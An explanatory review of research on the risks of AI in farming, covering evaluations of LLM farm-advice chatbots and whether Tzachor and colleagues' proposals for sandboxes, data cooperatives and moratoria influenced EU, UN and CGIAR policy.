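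Some failures appear only when thousands of farms use the same system. For example, software might advise a farmer to plant onions because the price is high. This is good advice on a test farm, but if 50,000 farmers follow it, the price collapses, even though the software has no bug and nobody has attacked it. Releasing the system in stages would help, provided that someone monitors the market as well as the fields and can stop the next stage.

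### Moratoria and the cost of caution

The authors would also give governments the power to suspend high-risk systems, meaning powerful experimental technologies that might cause overharvesting, excessive fertilization or damage to soil microbes over large areas. Public institutions would get support to assess these risks, and their findings would inform the decision to suspend a system.

A moratorium is the strongest of the remedies because it could stop a dangerous product from reaching any farms. It is also the hardest to use well, because officials would have to recognize the danger before the damage was done, which is difficult when soil deteriorates slowly. Tzachor and his co-authors do not say how much risk would justify a ban.

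Tzachor and his co-authors expect AI to be valuable in farming. They point out that some 690 million people are malnourished, and warn against letting risk assessments stifle innovation in a system so important to human wellbeing. This is a reason to match the amount of testing to the danger. A self-driving sprayer that can poison a field should be tested in a sandbox for a season, but an app that reads out the weather forecast probably doesn't need that.

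### Advice for Nigerian cassava farmers

ChatGPT came out nine months after the farming paper, and Tzachor was soon testing whether it could advise farmers. *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (Tzachor, Devare and colleagues, 2023) looked at two ways an LLM might help these services, by putting long scientific reports into simple language and by fitting its advice to a particular farm. Most of the eight authors, including Devare and King from the farming paper, worked for institutes in the CGIAR partnership.

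They tested GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, by asking it for technical advice for cassava farmers in Nigeria. Three of them, Koo, Devare and King, described the results in a blog post, *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* Some answers about weed control were too generic and did not mention the best practices for each stage of the crop's growth. Others recommended materials that a poor farmer might not be able to afford. The three called the answers "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful".

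Cassava grows slowly at first, and weeds that compete with it before its leaves cover the ground reduce the number, size and quality of its roots. Early weeding is critical, according to *Increasing cassava root yield on farmers' fields in Nigeria*. About 4.5 million Nigerian farmers grow the crop, and they harvest about 8 to 12 tonnes per hectare, compared with about 22 in Thailand. Advice to control weeds is correct but incomplete if it doesn't say when, because a farmer who weeds too late could still lose much of the crop.

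Other early tests were more favourable. In *Large language models can help boost food production* (2024), De Clercq, Nehring and colleagues cite a Nigerian study in which ChatGPT's answers to questions about growing rice were rated significantly higher than extension agents' answers. They also report that LLMs answered 93% of the questions correctly in an American exam for crop advisers. These results don't necessarily conflict with the cassava study, because the cassava researchers asked whether the advice was good enough for a poor farmer to use, while the rice researchers compared it with human advisers' answers. Kenya has about one extension agent per thousand farmers, so many farmers there would otherwise get no advice.

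*Large language models and agricultural extension services* proposes a design process that keeps human experts in the loop. Koo and colleagues recommend involving people who know AI and people who know small-scale farming, making data and local knowledge easier to find and reuse, designing services around farmers' needs, and teaching farmers and extension agents what LLMs can't do. Much of this comes from the 2022 paper, but the authors could now point to a fault that local agronomists could spot quickly.

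### Farm chatbots in 2026

The cassava test evaluated a 2023 chatbot, and models have improved a lot since then. The best recent evidence comes from organizations that build farm chatbots. One of them, Digital Green, runs FarmerChat, which reached over 165,000 farmers in Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria between April 2024 and March 2025, according to IFPRI, a food policy institute.

In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), Singh, Ganesh and colleagues at Digital Green measured how much of an expert's advice a model would give. Agronomists corrected answers to real questions from farmers in Bihar. The team split the corrected answers into separate facts, such as the dose of a fertilizer or the day to apply it, with about nine facts per answer. They then put about 1,200 new questions to each model and counted how many of the experts' facts appeared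 in its answers.

OpenAI's GPT-4o gave only 28.5% of these facts, or between two and three out of nine. After fine-tuning (further training) on the verified facts, it gave 51% to 59%, depending on the training data. In 200 questions about pesticides, the ordinary models contradicted the experts only about six times and the improved system about three times. At most two of the errors in any condition involved a dose more than twice the recommended one. As in the cassava test, answers were more often incomplete than wrong. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind today's best models, so the percentages probably understate what a new chatbot could do.

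Collis and colleagues got a more positive result from a smaller test, in which agronomists rated several LLMs' answers to 114 questions very highly, with no significant difference between the models. Counting facts is a harsher test than asking for a rating, since an agronomist may rate an answer as good even though it leaves out several things a colleague would have added. The choice of model matters more for people using an ordinary chatbot. Organic Grower (2026) reported that in a test on growing greenhouse cucumbers, accuracy varied widely and paid versions generally did better than free ones. Poor farmers are more likely to use the free versions.

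Farmers seem to like the services. In a survey of over 800 chatbot users in Kenya and Bihar, satisfaction was well above the usual level for digital farm services. But a third did not find the information easy to understand, and this was more common among those with less schooling. Of the farmers who had not acted on the advice, half said they couldn't get the supplies or couldn't afford them. Koo and colleagues had seen the same problem in the cassava answers. The survey probably makes the chatbots look somewhat better than they are, because 30% of the respondents had a degree or similar qualification, a far higher share than among smallholders generally.

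Some errors occur before the question reaches the model. Speech and translation software turned a farmer's Hindi word for "mushroom" into "mosquitoes", so the chatbot answered the wrong question. An agronomist who read only the final answer might find nothing wrong with it.

It is unclear how often an expert sees the answer. eTrade for all says that in most current services, extension agents or agronomists examine the results before they reach farmers. That can't be true of every answer on the telephone services that Collis and colleagues describe, where a farmer hears the reply within five to eight seconds. Digital Green's experts instead correct thousands of past answers, and the non-profit trains its models on the corrections. This reaches far more farmers than checking answers one at a time, but it doesn't let anyone stop a bad answer before a farmer receives it.

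None of these tests measured harvests. Singh and colleagues call for field trials, and partners of Collis and colleagues are preparing studies of the effect on yields and incomes. So far, there is decent evidence that farmers like the chatbots and that agronomists approve of many of the answers, but not that the chatbots help anyone grow more food.

### How much time is there to check?

In all three papers, on emergencies, farming and cassava, Tzachor and his co-authors asked for foresight and outside expertise before deployment. The cases differ most in how long the decision-maker can wait. A health ministry in a pandemic may have days, while a farm-machinery company can usually wait a growing season. The risk of damaging soil for decades is a good reason to make the company wait.

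Farming is slow, but a vendor may replace a chatbot's model before a one-season trial is over. The models Singh and colleagues tested were already out of date when the results were published in 2026. Sandboxes therefore suit tractors better than chatbots. For chatbots, Whittlestone's advice to do the work beforehand is more useful, because agronomists can write the questions and correct answers once and developers can quickly test every new version against them. Digital Green has released a set of expert-checked questions and answers that others could use in this way.

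Such a set needs updating because, as Singh and colleagues note, pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years. It would also help little against a pest nobody had seen before, because farmers would want advice within days, before agronomists had written the answers.

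## Have the papers influenced policy on AI?

The evidence that Tzachor's papers have influenced policy is thin, and the best of it concerns the 2023 study of LLMs rather than the papers on emergencies and farming. Press attention is the weakest sign of influence. Citation by researchers shows that specialists found a paper useful, and citation in a policy document shows that it reached people who advise governments. The strongest evidence would be a rule or programme that adopts a paper's proposal and credits the paper.

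### Press coverage and readers

The farming paper got some press. FoodNavigator covered it for the food industry on 2 March, a week after it came out, in *Risks of using AI to grow our food ‘poorly understood’ and ‘under-appreciated’* (2022). AIhub published the University of Cambridge's own text in April as *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022). Both articles include the same quotation from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted developers to reduce the risks early in the design, so they are closer to copies of one press release than to independent assessments of the paper.

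Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, gave Tzachor and colleagues' 2020 comment on emergencies an attention score of 73, which is in the top 5% of everything it tracks. Most research gets hardly any attention online, so other papers in *Nature Machine Intelligence* are a fairer comparison. The comment scored higher than 77% of them, but their average was 67.3, so the journal's most popular papers scored much higher.

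Most of the attention came from outside government and medicine. Altmetric classed 55 of the 79 X users who shared the comment as members of the public, 17 as scientists and two as practitioners, such as doctors. On Mendeley, a program for storing references, 82 people had saved it, at least 27 of them students.

As of April 2024, the latest mention of the comment recorded by Altmetric was from May 2022. Altmetric covers many policy documents as well as news and social media, so this suggests that few if any official reports cited the comment in those two years. Its coverage is incomplete, and a health ministry could have used the idea without publishing anything about it. Still, interest in the comment seems to have faded as the emergency that prompted it eased.

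Researchers have used the farming paper too, but some of them had helped write it. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper by Arnscheidt and colleagues, which cites it once. Devare and King co-wrote the 2023 study of LLMs, which continued the farming paper's work on advice for smallholders. These later papers show that the ideas remained in use at CSER and CGIAR, but not that the farming paper persuaded anyone who didn't already know its authors.

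### Three policy documents

Three recent documents on farm AI cover much of the same ground as the 2022 paper. *Ethical, legal and regulatory considerations relating to the use of AI* (2024) is a report on European law by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU). *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Digitalization and Data Governance for Food Security and Nutrition* (2026) is a note by the UN's High Level Panel of Experts on Food Security and Nutrition (HLPE-FSN). The third is a long report that a multilateral development bank published in 2025.

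| Document | Year | Cites the 2020 paper on emergencies? | Cites the 2022 paper on farming? | Cites the 2023 study of LLMs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 2024 | no | no | no |
| Development bank's report (main chapters) | 2025 | no | no | yes, for what LLMs could do for extension services |
| HLPE-FSN | 2026 | no | no | no |

The development bank's report credits the 2023 study with suggesting two uses for LLMs, simplifying science and tailoring advice. It also cites the blog post by Koo, Devare and King, but only for the difficulties that extension services already face, and it leaves out the disappointing results of their cassava test. The report warns elsewhere that chatbots may give generic or inaccurate advice, but it does not credit Tzachor and his co-authors for their warning about the technology.

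These three documents are a small sample of what governments and international bodies have published on farm AI, so the 2022 paper may well be cited elsewhere. It is still a little surprising that none of the three cites it, given how closely their subjects match its own.

### The UN panel's note

HLPE-FSN wrote its note for a forum of the Committee on World Food Security, held in Rome on 30 June 2026. The note warns that AI may serve smallholders badly where there is little data about them, that farmers may lose control of their data, and that a few companies own most of the models and data centres. The first two warnings are also central to the 2022 paper, which raises concerns about dependence on a few platforms as well. Yet the note's 14-page reference list contains no work with Tzachor as first author.

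The 2022 paper's absence from the list is little evidence of what the panel thought of it, because the list also omits the study by Galaz and colleagues and the 2019 review by Klerkx, Jakku and Labarthe. The panel wanted to know what AI tools had achieved in practice, so it relied mainly on reports from international organizations and studies of particular tools. The 2022 paper is a Perspective with no data of its own, so it was unlikely to feature much.

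The recommendations overlap in some places and differ in others:

| Subject | 2022 farming paper | 2026 UN note |
|---|---|---|
| Data | FAIR formats, and cooperatives owned by farmers | FAIR formats for publicly funded data, and control by communities and their representatives |
| Payment | Companies that profit from farmers' data should pay for it | Everyone who contributes data should get a clear and direct reward |
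| Testing | Supervised sandboxes, then release in stages | Release in small steps, judged by results such as yields and diets |
| Dangerous systems | Governments may suspend them | No equivalent |
| Power of companies | Farmers bargain through cooperatives | Publicly owned digital infrastructure, and a ban on advisers selling what they recommend |

The note's most useful addition is in the last row, which gives the example of Plantix, an app that set out to reduce pesticide use and later began selling pesticides to satisfy its investors. A sandbox would probably not have caught this problem. An app can identify every disease correctly in a trial and still recommend a spray where crop rotation would work, because its owner earns money from the spray. HLPE-FSN therefore wants procurement rules to separate those who give the advice from those who sell the remedy.

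It also calls for the owners of tractors, phones and sensors to be free to choose the software that runs on them. Manufacturers can use copyright law to stop farmers from modifying or repairing the software on machines they have bought, and can control where the data goes. The 2022 paper warned about farmers getting locked into proprietary systems but proposed no remedy this specific.

The note goes further than the 2022 paper on one aspect of failures that spread. It treats storing vital food data in a few commercial data centres as a danger in itself and calls for copies in several places. Like the 2022 paper, it sets no limit on how many farms may depend on one vendor. Publicly owned infrastructure would make farmers less dependent on companies, but a country that ran all its farm services on one public system would still have a single point of failure.

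One of its warnings is also relevant to the 2020 comment. If an agency lets an outside company's model decide who gets help first in a disaster, its staff may eventually be unable to do the job without the model. Ethics with urgency would involve checking whether the model works and who oversees it, but it would not necessarily preserve the staff's skills, which the agency would need if the model failed during the next disaster.

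The panel asked governments to revisit the committee's 2023 recommendations on food data and to agree on how to test vendors' claims before public bodies buy their products. It also suggested developing good practices for designing farm AI and working with the UN's new bodies on AI. Governments are not obliged to follow these expert suggestions.

### Similar ideas and the order of events

The European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, which public authorities supervise. The European Commission had already included them in its proposal for the Act in April 2021, before Tzachor and his co-authors submitted their 2022 paper that August. Britain's financial regulator had opened a sandbox for new financial products in 2016. Any influence probably went from the regulators to the paper.

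Other researchers also reached the subject independently. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the farming paper in February 2022, but *Managing the risks of artificial intelligence in agriculture* had already been submitted in June 2021 and accepted that November. Three groups, including Galaz and colleagues, were therefore writing about the dangers of farm AI at almost the same time. A policymaker who worried about those dangers in 2023 could have got the idea from any of them or from somewhere else.

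A shared idea is good evidence of influence only if people would have been unlikely to think of it otherwise. Almost any recent report on farm data would recommend the FAIR principles, which date from 2016, so their presence in the UN note is very weak evidence that its writers had read the papers. Sandboxes are becoming nearly as common, and the Indian state of Maharashtra provides for them in its farm AI policy for 2025 to 2029. It would be much stronger evidence if a ministry set aside public farmland and invited ethical hackers to test the security of the tractors there, because that combination is unusual.

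A paper can influence policy without being cited. Most of the ITU report's 40 footnotes are to laws, and its bibliography has two items, the AI Act and a UN resolution. The report could have drawn on a good deal of research without naming it. Officials also pick up ideas in meetings, where no one records the sources.

### How the AI Act treats farming

The Act's strictest ordinary rules apply to high-risk systems. Their developers must manage risks, keep records, use suitable data and make sure a human can intervene. ITU, describing the nearly final text in March 2024, said farm AI can fall under these rules in two main ways.

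First, AI may count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a farm robot. The ITU gives the example of a machine that kills weeds with lasers and might set fire to a field. Tractors are a partial exception, because the Act leaves them largely to the EU's existing rules on farm vehicles.

The other is through critical infrastructure. The Act's list covers road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not farming, so AI that manages a region's water might be high-risk, while AI that tells thousands of farms how much fertilizer to use probably isn't. Governments treated farming as critical in 2020, though, when they exempted it from pandemic restrictions. *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities* (2022), by Tzachor, Devare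 and colleagues, calls global agriculture "a safety-critical system", and CSER's classification counts food supply as a critical system.

That means the 2022 paper's main example of a failure that spreads would largely escape the strictest rules. ITU does not seem troubled by this. In its report, whose main editor worked for the tractor maker John Deere, ITU argues that farm AI poses more limited risks than AI in other sectors because the machines work in remote places with few people around. That is a fair point about runaway tractors, but Tzachor and his co-authors were mostly worried about farmers' livelihoods, the soil and the food supply, which can all be harmed when nobody is near the machines. ITU itself mentions a grain-sorting machine that lets toxins into food, which could harm people hundreds of miles away.

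The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so it applies to most farm machines.

Farm chatbots are more likely to come under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to other models that may be dangerous. These rules could help with errors in a model that many advice services share, although they were not designed for farming.

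Ó hÉigeartaigh sits on the panel of experts advising the EU, which gives him a more direct way to influence these rules than any citation would. He was appointed two years after the EU adopted the Act, so his appointment isn't evidence that the farming paper shaped the law. His advice could affect how the EU applies the Act from now on.

### CGIAR

CGIAR is the most direct route from the farming paper to farms, because Devare and King, who helped write it, worked there and CGIAR's institutes advise governments and farmers in many poor countries. CGIAR lists the paper on its website, with a summary of the proposals for data cooperatives and sandboxes. Research organizations routinely list what their staff publish, however, so the listing does not show that CGIAR adopted the paper's advice.

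CGIAR had already adopted the FAIR principles for data when Tzachor and his co-authors recommended them, so they were partly describing their colleagues' existing policy. CGIAR now leads AgPile, a project that follows the same principles to gather farm data from different regions and prepare it for use in AI. This closely matches what they had recommended, but CGIAR would probably have done something like it anyway.

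CGIAR institutes have also helped to build farm chatbots. The International Rice Research Institute and the maize and wheat centre CIMMYT both belonged to one of the five groups that Collis and colleagues described. The groups improved their services in monthly steps and regularly consulted users, much as the 2022 paper recommended. But many software companies work this way without having read about responsible innovation, so the paper may not have influenced them.

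Better evidence would be a CGIAR guideline that cites the paper as the reason for a rule, such as a requirement to test every new advice service in a sandbox. Data cooperatives would also be a good test, because no CGIAR policy on FAIR data already required them. If an institute gave a cooperative control of its farm data and cited the paper when explaining why, it would have fully adopted one of the paper's proposals.

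The 2023 study has at least a visible link to policy through CGIAR. Jawoo Koo, a director at CGIAR who co-wrote the study, peer-reviewed the development bank's report that cites it. Koo may or may not have suggested the citation, but reviewers are well placed to point out relevant work. Koo did not co-write the 2022 farming paper, which may be one reason the report's main chapters never mention it.
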